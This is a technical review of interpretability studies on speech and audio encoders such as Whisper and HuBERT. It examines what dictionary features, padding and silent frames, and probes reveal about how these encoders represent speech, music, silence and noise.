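For each feature, they took the recordings with the strongest activations and cut out one second of spectrogram centred on each active frame. They then averaged these windows point by point:

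A(b, τ) = [S₁(b, t₁ + τ) + … + S_N(b, t_N + τ)] / N

Here Sᵢ(b, t) is the log energy in frequency band b at time t in window i, tᵢ is the time of the active frame, and τ runs from half a second before that frame to half a second after it.

Averaging removes what the windows do not share. If three windows contain silence followed by "apple", "stone" and "me" respectively, their different vowels and consonants blur into speech energy in the right half of the average, while the left half stays quiet. Aparin and colleagues expected a feature for the start of a word to show energy on the right and a feature for the end of a word to show it on the left. Features 3249 and 3081 matched these patterns.

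The patterns do not show whether the features respond to the edges of speech or of individual words. The paper's main text describes them as marking the start and end of speech, while its appendix describes a search for features that mark the start and end of a word. People often run several words together without a gap, and a feature for word starts would respond to each of those words, while a feature for speech starts would respond only to the first. If the strongest activations came from words next to pauses, both kinds of feature would produce the same average. Sadov found a feature in Whisper tiny, number 17, that responds between words even when there is no silence, so a feature for word boundaries is possible.

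Aparin and colleagues conclude that the two HuBERT features are strongly specific to speech. Both were among the five features whose activation frequency differed most between speech and other audio. However, a detector for any sudden rise in volume would also fire more often in speech than in continuous music or steady rain. Testing the features on isolated barks and door slams would help rule out the possibility that they respond to volume alone. Aparin and colleagues report such features in several layers of both HuBERT and Whisper but show only the pair from HuBERT's layer 11.

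### What happens in padding frames

Whisper transcribes less accurately when the silent padding in its input is shortened or removed. *WhisperFlow* (2024), which describes a system for live transcription, reports an error rate of 0.048 with padding to the full 30 seconds, compared with 0.083 with five seconds of padding, 0.111 with one second and 0.097 with none. In the example transcripts, the shorter inputs led Whisper to add words, such as "A new adventure", after the real ones had ended.

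*Moonshine* points out that the architecture can process shorter inputs. But Whisper's encoder and decoder were trained only on 30-second segments, so a shorter input is unlike the training data for both. The error rates do not show whether the padding frames carry useful information or whether the decoder works best with the number of frames it was trained on.

Padding frames can affect the decoder's text even when they come after all the speech, though the evidence here is a single example. *NPUsper* (2026), which adapts Whisper to mobile phones, normally prevents the decoder from attending to these frames. Without this restriction, the most likely next token for one recording began to differ after the tenth step, although the encoder's output was the same.

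Attention could explain how information about speech reaches these frames. In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, Reid combined the attention patterns from all of Whisper tiny's encoder blocks for one clip, weighting them by their gradients. Each frame attended mostly to its neighbours until the speech ended at about frame 500, and every later frame attended back to the end of the speech.

Distance alone cannot explain this pattern. The last padding frame is about 20 seconds after the end of the speech, with hundreds of other padding frames in between. Position does affect attention during speech. *Speaking Clearly* (2025) removed the position vectors from Whisper's encoder, and a measure of how strongly frames attend to nearby positions fell from 0.031 to 0.005. But the padding frames seem to attend to the end of the speech based on its content, perhaps because it is the nearest place that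 differs from padding.

Whisper may not need most of this long-range attention. When Reid limited each frame to attending to 75 frames (1.5 seconds) on either side, the transcript lost its opening words but was still fairly accurate. Under that limit, information can travel at most 75 frames in each of the four blocks, or about 300 in total. With speech ending at frame 500, the last 700 frames would receive no information from it. With a limit of 20 frames, only "I'm joined today" remained, and with a limit of ten the transcript was empty. But the limit also restricts the frames that contain speech, so these failures do not show that the padding frames were necessary.

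Reid removed words from a transcript by swapping in frames from an input that was all padding. Those frames could not contain any information about the speech in the clip. Frames from the padding after a real sentence may contain information about that sentence, so the two kinds of padding frame are not interchangeable.

### Speaker information in silent frames

The most detailed evidence about what silent frames contain comes from HuBERT. *Silence is Sweeter Than Speech* (Feng, Hsu and Lee, 2022) trained simple classifiers on HuBERT's vectors to identify the speakers in recordings from VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrities' voices.

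They first divided each recording into ten equal fragments and averaged the vectors in each one. The classifier learned a weight for each fragment, and they multiplied this weight by the length of the fragment's vector to measure how much the fragment contributed:

contribution of fragment i = wᵢ × ‖fᵢ‖

The last fragment contributed most, and it also contained the most silence. To check whether its position was the reason, the researchers shuffled the fragments of the test recordings before HuBERT processed them. The fragment that had been last still contributed most after it was moved to the middle.

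They then added silence a tenth as long as the recording and trained a separate classifier on each fragment. The table gives the share of recordings for which each classifier identified the right speaker.

| Fragment the classifier received | Silence added at the front | Silence added at the end | No silence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added silence | 0.499 | 0.536 | – |
| First tenth of the recording | 0.337 | 0.382 | 0.418 |
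| Second to ninth tenths | 0.364–0.410 | 0.364–0.433 | 0.418–0.440 |
| Last tenth of the recording | 0.416 | 0.354 | 0.423 |

Silence added at the front scored about 8 points higher than the best fragment of the original recording, and silence added at the end scored about 10 points higher. The added silence contains no speech, so any information about the speaker found there must come from elsewhere in the recording. This makes the experiment much stronger than a comparison of natural pauses, which can contain breaths and echoes of the speaker's voice.

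When Feng and colleagues added silence to the front of recordings, the speech fragments became less useful. The score for the first tenth fell from 0.418 to 0.337, while the score for the last tenth hardly changed. The researchers conclude that silent frames gather speaker information from the other fragments. But copying information to one frame does not remove it from another, so gathering alone doesn't explain the fall. Perhaps the frames nearest the edge of a recording normally hold extra speaker information, and the added silence holds it instead.

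It is also unclear whether silent frames contain more speaker information than speech frames or just make it easier to extract. The vectors for speech vary with its vowels and consonants, and a linear classifier has to identify the speaker despite this variation. An added silence has no vowels or consonants of its own, so the same amount of speaker information could be easier to extract from its vectors.

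When the classifier could use the whole recording, adding silence helped only a little. Accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.4% for HuBERT base, from 89.0% to 89.2% for HuBERT large and from 73.9% to 74.8% for wav2vec 2.0. Doubling the length of the added silence removed the benefit in all three models. Feng and colleagues also found that accuracy was 30% to 50% lower for recordings that were less than about 5% silent. This is weaker evidence, because constant background noise would both reduce the silence in a recording and make the speaker harder to identify.

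A later study found that context changes how another encoder, WavLM, represents silence. In *Segmented vs. Contextual Phoneme Encoding for Cross-Language Audio Deepfake Detection*, Nallaguntla, Fursule and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish real from synthetic speech using only the silent parts. The equal error rate (the error rate at the setting where a detector mistakes real speech for fake as often as fake for real) was 16.37% when WavLM processed each silent stretch alone, and 5.51% when it processed the whole recording first.

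Nallaguntla and colleagues warn that the silent frames may retain information from neighbouring speech. But context lowered the error rate even more for simple vowels, from 37.43% to 5.18%, so its effect isn't specific to silence. The result for isolated silence also shows that quiet audio has useful properties of its own. For example, room tone in a real recording may differ from the background that a speech synthesiser produces.

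Neither experiment included Whisper. *Where Does Timbre Hide?* (2026) finds that Whisper, like HuBERT, represents speakers most clearly in its early layers, but the reported results do not separate silent frames from speech. Whisper's padding frames attend back to speech, so they could receive speaker information in the same way, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### What a "silence feature" might represent

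If a feature's strongest activations all fall in silent frames, someone who labels it by listening to them will hear nothing and may label it "silence". HuBERT's results show why this label can be wrong. For example, a feature that was active in the pauses of recordings with deep voices, but not in other pauses, would represent a property of the speaker even though no voice is audible when it fires.

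Changing one thing at a time would help identify what the feature represents. If the researcher changes the speaker but keeps the silence the same, the activation of a true silence feature should not change. If the researcher replaces room tone with zeros, a feature for room tone should stop activating, while a feature for pauses should remain active. Sadov's labels are more specific than "silence" because they describe what comes before or after it, but they are based on listening rather than controlled changes like these.

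The ambiguity also complicates steering, because deleting a feature that is active in silence could remove information about the speaker or the end of a sentence. Any change in the transcript might then have little to do with silence. The added frames in Feng and colleagues' experiment contained no sound, so even a feature that responds only to digital silence could carry such information.

### Are the activations unusually large?

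Image models offer a possible parallel to HuBERT's silent frames, which have little content of their own and hold information about the whole recording. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* describes vectors with unusually large norms in plain background areas of images, which the models reuse for internal computation. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces these vectors to a small set of neurons and moves them to other positions by activating those neurons there. Earlier work had found that the vectors hold information about the whole image.

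Similar behaviour occurs in speech recognisers, but the known cases are in the parts that produce text. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) finds extremely large activations in a language model connected to speech and video encoders. *Outlier Reduction with Gated Attention for Improved Post-training Quantization* (2024) finds attention heads in Whisper's decoder that give most of their weight to the token for the transcription task. That token contributes very small values, so attending to it changes almost nothing.

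No published study seems to have measured whether Whisper's encoder produces unusually long vectors for silence or padding. Feng and colleagues' results don't show whether HuBERT does, because their measure multiplies the classifier's weight by the length of the vector. Silence could score highest because its vectors are long or because the classifier gives them more weight.

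## Are speech, music and environmental sounds kept apart inside the encoder?

Whisper small's dictionary features do not form three separate groups for speech, music and environmental sounds. The features that fire more often for speech are mostly different from those that fire more often for music. Environmental sounds have almost no features of their own, because nearly every feature that fires more often for them than for speech also fires more often for music than for speech. This result depends heavily on how Aparin and colleagues counted the features. A different recogniser has a direction that separates speech from silence almost perfectly, but those two are easy to tell apart.

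### How a feature gets a domain

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin and colleagues compared recordings from three domains: speech, music and environmental sounds. For each dictionary feature, they measured the activation frequency in each domain in two ways:

- Per frame, it is the share of the domain's frames in which the feature is active.
- Per clip, it is the share of the domain's clips in which the feature is active at least once.

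A feature is domain-specialised if its frequency in one domain exceeds its frequency in every other domain by at least a threshold τ:

f(domain) − f(other domain) ≥ τ, for every other domain

The thresholds were 0.2, 0.1 and 0.04 per frame, and 0.5 and 0.3 per clip.

Suppose a feature fires in 60% of music clips, 25% of sound clips and 10% of speech clips. Its rate for music is higher by 0.35 than for sounds and by 0.50 than for speech. The assignment depends on whether the smaller difference, 0.35, clears the threshold τ, so the feature counts as music at τ = 0.3 and is unassigned at τ = 0.5.

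Aparin and colleagues then repeated the comparison for each pair of domains and combined the labels. When the comparison includes only music and speech, the feature in the example counts as music even at τ = 0.5. Comparing domains in pairs also allows a feature to have two labels, as the invented features in this table show for τ = 0.3.

| Music clips | Sound clips | Speech clips | Label from all three domains | Labels after adding pairs |
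|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 10% | Music | Music |
| 60% | 50% | 10% | None | Music and sounds |
| 20% | 15% | 70% | Speech | Speech |
| 0% | 2% | 0% | None | None |

### Whisper small, layer by layer

Aparin and colleagues report each layer's shares without counting features that have two labels. Per clip, music features are the largest group in Whisper small, at about 20 to 28% of the features, with a peak near layer 5. Speech features peak at about 13% in the middle layers, then drop sharply after layer 6 to only a few per cent at layer 7. Per frame, the share of speech features instead rises from about 2% at layer 6 to about 3.5% at layer 7.

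Both changes can happen at once because the two measures pick out different features. A feature that fires in 10% of speech frames and 2% of all other frames, and at least once in almost every clip, would count as a speech feature per frame, at τ = 0.04, but not per clip. The reverse is true of a feature that fires for a single frame in most speech clips and never elsewhere.

Aparin and colleagues suggest that some layers represent speech more locally, in specific frames. But each layer has its own dictionary, so an abrupt change between two layers could also come from differences between their dictionaries. Retraining the dictionaries from a different random start and repeating the count would show how stable the shares are.

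At layers 6 and 7, music features also activate more strongly than speech and sound features, averaging about 3 to 6 when active, compared with 0.5 to 2 for the others. Aparin and colleagues take this as a sign that Whisper has a dedicated set of features for music.

In most layers, almost all the sound features are also music features, while the speech features form a separate group. This holds both per frame and per clip. Aparin and colleagues explain the overlap by saying that many sound features fire more often in music than in environmental recordings, so they also fall in the music group. Whisper has fewer features for speech than for music, and they suggest that it may compress speech more strongly or represent it more efficiently, but they did not test either idea.

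### How HuBERT differs

HuBERT has more speech features than Whisper when counted per clip, but fewer when counted per frame. It has almost no features for environmental sounds alone. Aparin and colleagues think HuBERT is more sensitive to properties of a whole recording, while Whisper has more features for the content of particular frames. They attribute this difference to the models' different training tasks and data.

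The per-clip count is weak evidence that features respond to whole recordings. HuBERT's feature for the start of speech, for example, could fire in nearly every speech clip but in very few frames. The per-clip count would then include it as a speech feature, even though it marks only the moment when speech begins.

HuBERT's music features do not stand out by their strength either. Features from all three domains have average activations between about 0.4 and 1.0.

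The two models also have few features in common. Aparin and colleagues looked for pairs of features, one from each model, that were active together in more than half of the frames in which either was active. In the last layer, 180 of HuBERT's 6,144 features had such a match in Whisper on LibriSpeech, 13 on FSD50K and 6 on music. Even if both models had the same share of music features, those features would mostly respond to different moments in the music.

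### How much of the music result comes from the method?

All the music came from one collection, MTG-Jamendo, while the environmental sounds came from six. Most music has a beat or sustained notes, so a feature for either could fire in most music clips. Environmental recordings have much less in common. ESC-50 has 50 classes of equal size, so a perfect detector of dog barks would fire in only 2% of its clips and could not reach a lead of 0.3. The laughter and sneezing features that the label search found might fall short of 0.3 for the same reason.

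The scarcity of sound features is therefore partly built into the method. A measure of selectivity would be fairer. For example, a neuron that fired in 2% of sound clips and no clips of any other kind would count as perfectly selective by the entropy measure that Kawamura and colleagues used for M2D.

Clip length affects the per-clip measure, because a feature has more chances to fire in a longer clip. If a feature fires at random in 0.1% of frames, whatever the sound, the chance that it fires at least once in a clip of n frames is

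1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is 22% for a five-second clip (250 frames) and 78% for a 30-second clip (1,500 frames). If the music clips lasted 30 seconds and the other clips lasted five, the feature would count as a music feature even at τ = 0.5. Real activations tend to occur in consecutive frames, which would weaken the effect of clip length.

Aparin and colleagues do not say how they cut the MTG-Jamendo clips for this analysis. The dataset consists of whole tracks, so its clips could easily have been the longest, and the bias would then favour music. In a separate test of how stable the features are, their samples averaged about 3.4 seconds for MTG-Jamendo, 3 seconds for FSD50K and 30 seconds for LibriSpeech. With those lengths, the bias would favour speech.

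Padding could distort the per-frame measure. A five-second clip fills a sixth of Whisper's frames, and the rest are padding. If the count includes padding, a feature that fires in 12% of the clip's real frames and never in padding has a frequency of only 2%. The paper does not specify whether the count includes padding.

The domains also overlap in content. FSD50K is classed as environmental sound but includes musical instruments, so a guitar feature could activate in both domains. MELD, one of the speech collections, contains audience laughter as well as dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*.

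The dictionaries were trained on three times as much music as environmental sound, which probably produced more music features. This imbalance cannot explain the differences between Whisper and HuBERT, because their dictionaries were trained on the same mix.

Whisper's early dictionaries also contain many near-copies of features. When Aparin and colleagues tested them on music, 1,328 of the 6,144 features in layer 4 had a close match within the same dictionary, compared with 30 in HuBERT. By layer 12, Whisper's count had fallen to 65. Each near-copy is counted separately, so the large share of music features in the early and middle layers may represent far fewer musical properties.

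Most features do not belong to a single domain. Measured per clip, the music and speech shares would add up to only about 41% even if they peaked in the same layer. The per-frame thresholds exclude even more features. On average, 50 of the 6,144 features are active in each frame, so the average feature is active in about 0.8% of frames. To pass even the lowest threshold, a feature has to be active in at least 4% of one domain's frames, about five times as often.

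### Two groups fit better than three

The labelled features are better described as a split between speech and everything else than as separate groups for speech, music and sounds. Any one comparison can assign a feature to only one domain, so a feature labelled both "music" and "sounds" must get its labels from different comparisons. Music and sounds cannot each lead the other, so both must lead speech by at least τ. The double label therefore shows only that the feature fires less often for speech than for music or sounds. Nearly all the sound features have this double label, so "non-speech" would be a more accurate name for them.

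The large group with only the music label is harder to interpret, because some of these features may be specific to music while others may be general non-speech features that narrowly missed a second label. For example, at τ = 0.3, a feature that fires in 60% of music clips, 35% of sound clips and 10% of speech clips gets only the music label, even though it fires more than three times as often for environmental sounds as for speech.

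Environmental sound is also a loose category. Its members may resemble sounds outside the category more than they resemble each other, so an encoder that groups sounds by their acoustic properties won't necessarily represent rain, dogs and keyboards together. In M2D, the general-audio encoder, Kawamura and colleagues found that one dataset's neurons for trains overlapped more with a second dataset's neurons for wind than with the second dataset's neurons for trains. They think the train recordings contained wind noise.

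### Separate features do not mean separate spaces

Two groups of features can fire for different sounds even if their directions occupy the same part of activation space. *DeCodec* (2025) describes an audio codec with a stricter separation. The codec is designed to split the representation of a mixed recording into two separate subspaces, one for speech and one for background sound. Whisper has no component that does this.

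Aparin and colleagues plotted the encoder weights of their features on a two-dimensional map, coloured by domain. They used t-SNE, a method that keeps close neighbours together but distorts larger distances, so the map cannot show whether speech and music have separate subspaces. Measuring the angles between the directions of speech and music features would test this better.

An overall similarity score alone would not settle whether an encoder keeps speech, music and environmental sounds apart. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) compares how Whisper large-v2 represents seven speaking styles, using a similarity score (CKA) with a maximum of 1. Every pair of styles scored between 0.92 and 1.00 at every encoder layer, yet a linear probe identified the style with about 51% accuracy at the first layer and 83% at the last, compared with 14% for guessing. The differences between styles were small relative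 to what they shared, but consistent enough for a probe to find. Speech and music could likewise share most of their structure and still be easy to separate.

### A direction from silence to speech

If an encoder separates speech from everything else, a single direction might be enough to tell them apart. Zulawski, in *Where Do AED Hallucinations Come From?*, looked for such a direction in a multilingual recogniser that, like Whisper, has an encoder and a decoder.

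Zulawski tested whether a linear probe could distinguish speech from non-speech at each encoder layer, using 1,500 examples of each. The speech was English that the model had not seen in training. The non-speech was mainly pure silence, located by alignment software, with some less clear cases such as cheering crowds. Zulawski averaged each example's frame vectors at each layer and trained the probe on the averages. Accuracy was between 0.999 and 1.000 at every layer, including the first.

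At the layer Zulawski plotted, the direction along which the examples varied most accounted for 42% of their variance, with silent examples at one end and speech at the other. This partly reflects the choice of examples, since half were silent and half were speech, and that contrast is likely to be the largest difference between them. A collection of songs, rain recordings and conversations might vary most along a different direction.

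Clean silence and clean speech differ in almost every acoustic property, and loudness alone could separate most of the examples. The perfect score at the first layer is consistent with this, since the distinction needs hardly any processing. Harder distinctions emerge gradually. For example, Glazer and colleagues' probe for distinguishing clean from difficult speech was only 58.4% accurate at the start of Whisper's encoder and peaked only at layer 27.

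Clip length may have helped too, if the silences were shorter than the speech. Zulawski checked for this in a later test of the decoder, described in *AED Hallucinations - The Decoder Knows Too*. That test also used harder non-speech examples, from recordings with sparse speech, long pauses and background noise. Using clips of similar length in both classes lowered accuracy from 0.942 to 0.894 at the first decoder layer, but only from 0.973 to 0.969 at the last. Length therefore explains little of the result at the last layer. The encoder has not been checked in the same way.

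Glazer and colleagues tested Whisper on 400 speech clips and 400 non-speech clips, which included environmental recordings and white noise. They concentrated on non-speech clips that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. A linear probe on the vector for the last token of the transcript separated the two classes perfectly at decoder layers 10 to 28. The decoder had already produced its text by then, so the probe may have detected differences in length or wording between invented text and real transcripts. The result therefore does not show that Whisper's encoder separates speech from non-speech equally well.

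A good control for the encoder would be "quilted" speech, which preserves the low-level acoustic features of speech but destroys its structure, so it contains no intelligible words. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) used this control on its model's audio encoder and found that a region of 340 units responded less to quilted speech than to intelligible speech. The drop was very consistent across units but small (d′ = −0.19, about a fifth of a standard deviation). The region must therefore respond to something beyond acoustic energy, though most of its response may still depend on simpler properties. Nobody seems to have run this control on the direction that Zulawski found.

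### What lies between silence and speech

The examples that fell between the two groups are more informative than the probe's perfect score. Zulawski found them by projecting every example onto the probe's direction, then listened to them. They included crowd noise, background conversations, shouts and songs with lyrics in the background.

A cheering crowd can be louder than a person talking, so if the direction measured only loudness, the crowd should lie with the speech or beyond it. Its position in the gap suggests that the direction measures something closer to how speech-like a sound is. Background chatter is less informative because it is both quieter than ordinary speech and harder to understand. Zulawski gives no count of these cases and calls the evidence circumstantial. Loud rain and instrumental music would be a clearer test, since a direction for speech should place both near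 silence.

The model can hallucinate text even when the encoder places a sound near silence. In the next experiment, described in *AED Hallucinations - Causal Intervention*, Zulawski pushed non-speech examples further from speech along this direction, which stopped 18 of about 35 hallucinations. All 18 examples had started close to the centre of the non-speech group, at most 16% of the way to the centre of the speech group, so something other than resemblance to speech along this direction must have triggered the text.

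Whisper's encoder also represents differences among non-speech clips that matter for hallucinations, even if it does not divide the clips neatly into music and environmental sounds. In their follow-up study, Aparin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on non-speech recordings alone, to separate those that Whisper's filter mistook for speech from those it rejected. The classifiers worked better in deeper layers of the encoder.

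### Speech over music

Much real audio mixes speech, music or environmental sounds. In *Whilter*, Ravenscroft, Close and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on top of Whisper small's frozen encoder to find unwanted material in speech recordings from podcasts and video sites. Two annotators had labelled 21,414 clips for background music, noise and other properties. The table compares the classifier's results with those of BEATs, a general-audio encoder fine-tuned on the same clips, and inaSpeechSegmenter, an existing tool that divides recordings into speech, music and noise.

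| System | Share of clips with music that it found | Share of its music detections that were right | F1 for music | F1 for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small with trained classifier | 90.8% | 68.2% | 77.9% | 63.2% |
| BEATs | 92.6% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 63.7% |
| inaSpeechSegmenter | 22.7% | 65.0% | 33.7% | 9.0% |

Whisper's encoder evidently retains information about music when someone is talking over it. A classifier using the encoder's features found nearly as many of the clips with music as BEATs did, although it raised more false alarms. The classifier had four transformer layers of its own, so this result does not show that music has a simple direction in the encoder.

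Ravenscroft and colleagues think inaSpeechSegmenter did badly partly because it labels overlapping speech and music as speech. Any scheme that allows only one label at a time will miss such overlap. The domain analysis in *AudioSAE* also gave each recording a single domain, so it does not show whether music features stay active when speech is present. Mixing the same song with speech at different levels and tracking the song's features would show whether they do.

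### Singing

Singing is both voice and music, but the domain analysis counts a song's vocals as music. A feature for the human voice might fire in 80% of speech clips, 50% of music clips and 20% of sound clips. At τ = 0.3 it would be labelled as both speech and music, because it fires more often in each of those domains than in sounds. Few features seem to behave this way, since the speech and music groups hardly overlap. However, the sound clips include laughter and other vocal sounds, which would narrow the gap between sounds and the other two domains for any general voice feature.

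Whisper transcribes singing, but often badly. *Automatic Lyric Transcription for Greek Songs* (2026) reports word error rates of 92.3% for Whisper small, 65.1% for medium and 53.6% for large on Greek songs. After further training on Greek singing, the best rates were 33.6%, 30.3% and 28.4%. According to the paper, ordinary speech training is not enough because singing stretches vowels, compresses rhythms and alters speech sounds. Some of the original errors may come from the Greek rather than the singing, since Whisper transcribes some languages better than others. The results also cannot show whether the encoder treats singing as music or as unusual speech, because either could produce a poor transcript.

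Some of what encoders learn from speech carries over to singing. *voice2mode* (2026) tests HuBERT and two versions of wav2vec 2.0, all trained on speech, on recordings of soprano singing. Classifiers using features from the encoders' layers could distinguish four phonation modes, which are ways of producing the voice, such as breathy or pressed.

Songs with vocals and instruments on separate tracks would allow a more direct test in Whisper. If its music features respond only to the instrument track and its speech features only to the vocal track, the encoder separates the two sources within a song. If the music features also respond to the vocal track, they may represent sustained pitch or a regular beat from any source.

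## Is each sound carried by one feature or spread over many?

How widely a sound appears to be spread across features depends on the test. A few dictionary features can be enough to detect a sound such as background noise in a speech encoder's activations, but many hundreds of others also carry traces of it. The evidence for a sound also seems to be concentrated in fewer features in an encoder trained on descriptions of sounds than in speech encoders. These counts depend on the dictionary as well as the encoder. When researchers trained a second dictionary on the same layer of HuBERT, it reproduced about half of the first one's features on speech and fewer on environmental sounds.

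### Detecting noise and erasing it

Aparin and colleagues applied top-k probing and unlearning to four tasks: identifying a speaker's gender, telling clean speech from noisy speech, recognising five accents, and recognising five emotions. Only the noise task, which used 2,500 clean and 2,500 noisy recordings, concerns non-speech sound.

For each task, they ranked the 6,144 features by Fisher score. For two classes, its usual form is

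Fisher score = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

where μ is a feature's average activation in each class and σ is its standard deviation. A high score means that the feature differs much more between the classes than within them.

They then rebuilt the encoder's vectors from only the k highest-ranked features (top-k probing) or from all the others (unlearning), and trained a new linear classifier each time.

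About 10 to 150 features captured most of the information for the two-class tasks, while accents and emotions took 500 to 3,000. Erasing the information completely took about 2,000 features. Aparin and colleagues give this 2,000 figure for the tasks as a group and explain it by pointing to accent, which depends on many cues, so the figure for noise alone may be different.

The retraining makes unlearning a demanding test because a new classifier can learn to use whatever features are left. It fails only when little usable information remains, whereas a classifier with fixed weights would fail as soon as it lost the features it relied on most.

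### How faint traces add up

The two results are compatible if the information is redundant. Suppose noise shifts a feature's average activation by d standard deviations, and activations follow a normal distribution. If the classes are equally common, the best classifier using that feature alone is right with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If n such features vary independently, they are as informative together as one feature with a shift of d√n.

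| Features available | Shift of each (d) | Accuracy of one alone | Combined shift (d√n) | Accuracy of all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 strong | 3 | 93% | 3 | 93% |
| 100 weak | 0.3 | 56% | 3 | 93% |
| 2,000 faint | 0.05 | 51% | 2.24 | 87% |

The strong feature is enough to detect the noise. But without it, a retrained classifier could reach the same accuracy with the hundred weak features. Deleting those as well would still leave the 2,000 faint ones. Real features are not independent, so their combined accuracy would be lower than in the table, but combining many weak features would still help.

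A feature can differ between clean and noisy recordings without responding to the noise itself. For example, noise can mask an "s" and weaken the feature that responds to that speech sound. A classifier can use such differences to detect noise even after every feature that responds to the noise itself has been removed.

Scoring features one at a time probably makes both counts larger than necessary. The top-ranked features may include near-copies of each other, which add little to a probe. A feature that is informative only in combination with others gets a low score, so unlearning removes it late. Searching over groups of features might find smaller sets that work as well.

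### The letter A behind the 19–27% figure

The abstract of *AudioSAE* reports that 19–27% of features must be removed to erase a concept. It also mentions environmental noises, laughter and whispering, but the percentages come from an experiment on the spoken letter "A".

Aparin and colleagues used recordings of five people saying the letters of the English alphabet. They deleted features from HuBERT's last layer, starting with those that best distinguished "A" from the other vowels, and retrained a classifier after each deletion. Removing 1,152 features, or 19%, almost entirely erased "A". The classifier still recognised the other vowels well until more than 27% of the features had been deleted.

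Detecting a vowel took far fewer features. In a test on layer 9, one or two of the highest-ranked features were enough to distinguish a vowel from other vowels with high accuracy.

The number needed for erasure also depended on the classifier. The 19% figure comes from logistic regression without regularisation. With standard L2 regularisation, 160 to 400 features were enough, or about 3–6% of the dictionary. L2 regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss:

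penalty = ½ × (w₁² + w₂² + …)

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the classifier's weights. If a feature differs by 1 between two classes, a weight of 1 separates their scores by 1 and adds a penalty of 0.5. If the feature differs by only 0.01, the same separation needs a weight of 100, which adds a penalty of 5,000. The regularised classifier therefore does not use faint traces that an unregularised one would.

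Aparin and colleagues prefer the unregularised test because a penalty can hide information that is still present. But they had more features than training recordings, and the classifier converged poorly. A classifier trained on so few recordings can fit them perfectly and still fail on new ones, so failure does not prove that the information is gone.

With a regularised classifier, erasing a vowel took 160 to 400 dictionary features. It took more coordinates than that in HuBERT's original activations, even though they have only 768. This is some evidence that the dictionary concentrates information. There is no comparable result for laughter or coughing, because Aparin and colleagues did not run top-k probing or unlearning on those labels.

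### Seven encoders compared

In their ICML 2026 audit, Batra and colleagues also removed and steered features in the seven encoders and corrupted the audio in controlled ways. In CLAP-HTSAT, a version of CLAP, about eight features held most of the evidence for a label, fewer than in the speech encoders.

The difference fits the models' training. CLAP learns from written descriptions, so it benefits from representing "dog barking" in a form that is easy to compare with those words. A speech recogniser benefits less from keeping all its information about a bark in one place. However, eight features per label still means that a sound is spread over several features, and the number depends on how much of the evidence a researcher requires the features to cover.

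Batra and colleagues also found that when they corrupted the audio, the sparse Whisper-S features that a classifier relied on stopped firing, even though the overall embedding kept nearly the same direction. Whisper-S had the largest drop in score of the encoders they tested.

A toy vector shows how this can happen. Let the first number represent everything that recordings have in common and the second represent a siren:

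clean = (10, 1)

corrupted = (10, 0.3)

These vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means identical directions. If the siren feature activates only when the second number exceeds 0.5, it activates for the clean recording but not for the corrupted one. In a Top-k autoencoder, corruption can also turn off a feature by activating others that take its place among the k largest.

The encoder may still represent a sound after a feature for it stops firing. The second number in the toy vector is still 0.3, and a linear probe could use it. A probe on the full vector might therefore be more reliable than a single dictionary feature for monitoring Whisper for sirens in noisy conditions.

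Batra and colleagues also used transcoders to follow features from layer to layer. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the next layer's vector instead of rebuilding its own input. The best transcoders explained 99.8% of the variance in the next layer. Yet in Whisper-S, the researchers found no routes between layers that were specific to one class of sound. Across all the transitions they examined, explained variance had a correlation of only 0.123 with how class-specific the features were.

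A transcoder can reach high explained variance without finding separate paths for dog and siren sounds. Each block only adds to the residual stream, so the transcoder can predict much of the next layer's vector by copying the current one.

The choice of layer can also affect whether a sound seems to be carried by one feature or many. *Listening at the Right Layer* (2026) compares audio encoders with different kinds of training and finds that using the last layer lowers scores by at least 10 points in about half of the combinations of encoder and task. The largest drops are 24 to 38 points. If an earlier layer represents a sound more clearly, a dictionary for the last layer may make the sound seem spread over more features than it is in the earlier layer.

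### Thousands of neurons per sound

Each sound appears to be spread even more widely across individual neurons. *AND* (Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) used ESC-50 to label the neurons of AST, the sound tagger, and BEATs, the general-audio encoder. Both models work directly on the kinds of sound that Whisper leaves out of its transcripts, though neither is a speech encoder.

Audio Network Dissection first uses an audio language model to describe every clip in words. For each neuron, another language model summarises what the descriptions of the most activating clips have in common. The method then removes any point that also appears in the summary for the least activating clips. If both summaries include "clear", for example, clarity cannot explain the neuron's behaviour. Finally, the method extracts words for sounds and acoustic properties from what is left.

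The researchers checked one version of the method on output neurons, whose correct labels are known because each neuron corresponds to one ESC-50 class. It labelled all 50 correctly in AST, 76% in a fully fine-tuned BEATs, and 58% in a BEATs whose inner layers stayed frozen. Neurons inside a network have no known labels, so the researchers themselves rated the summaries for 120 such neurons in AST. The average rating was 3.49 out of 5.

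For each sound class, Wu and colleagues then switched off every neuron whose label included that class and measured the change in the network's output scores.

| Network | Neurons switched off, average per class | Drop for the chosen class | Drop for other classes | Drop after switching off 3,000 random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST | 2,808 | 10.73 | 6.83 | 13.5 |
| BEATs, fully fine-tuned | 2,677 | 2.00 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
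| BEATs, inner layers frozen | 2,906 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.7 |

In AST, switching off random neurons did more damage than switching off the labelled ones, so the drop of 10.73 alone does not show that the method found the right neurons. The difference between the chosen class and the others is better evidence. In the fine-tuned BEATs, the chosen class lost about four times as much as the rest, but in the frozen version the effect was barely selective.

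Most of these neurons are shared between sounds. An alternative labelling method in the same study gave every neuron exactly three of the 50 classes, which put an average of 3,317 of AST's neurons in each class. AST must therefore have about 55,000 neurons in the layers studied, so the original method's 2,808 neurons per class means that the average neuron had between two and three labels. When Wu and colleagues switched off the "water drops" neurons in the fine-tuned BEATs, the model also got worse at recognising flushing toilets and pouring water.

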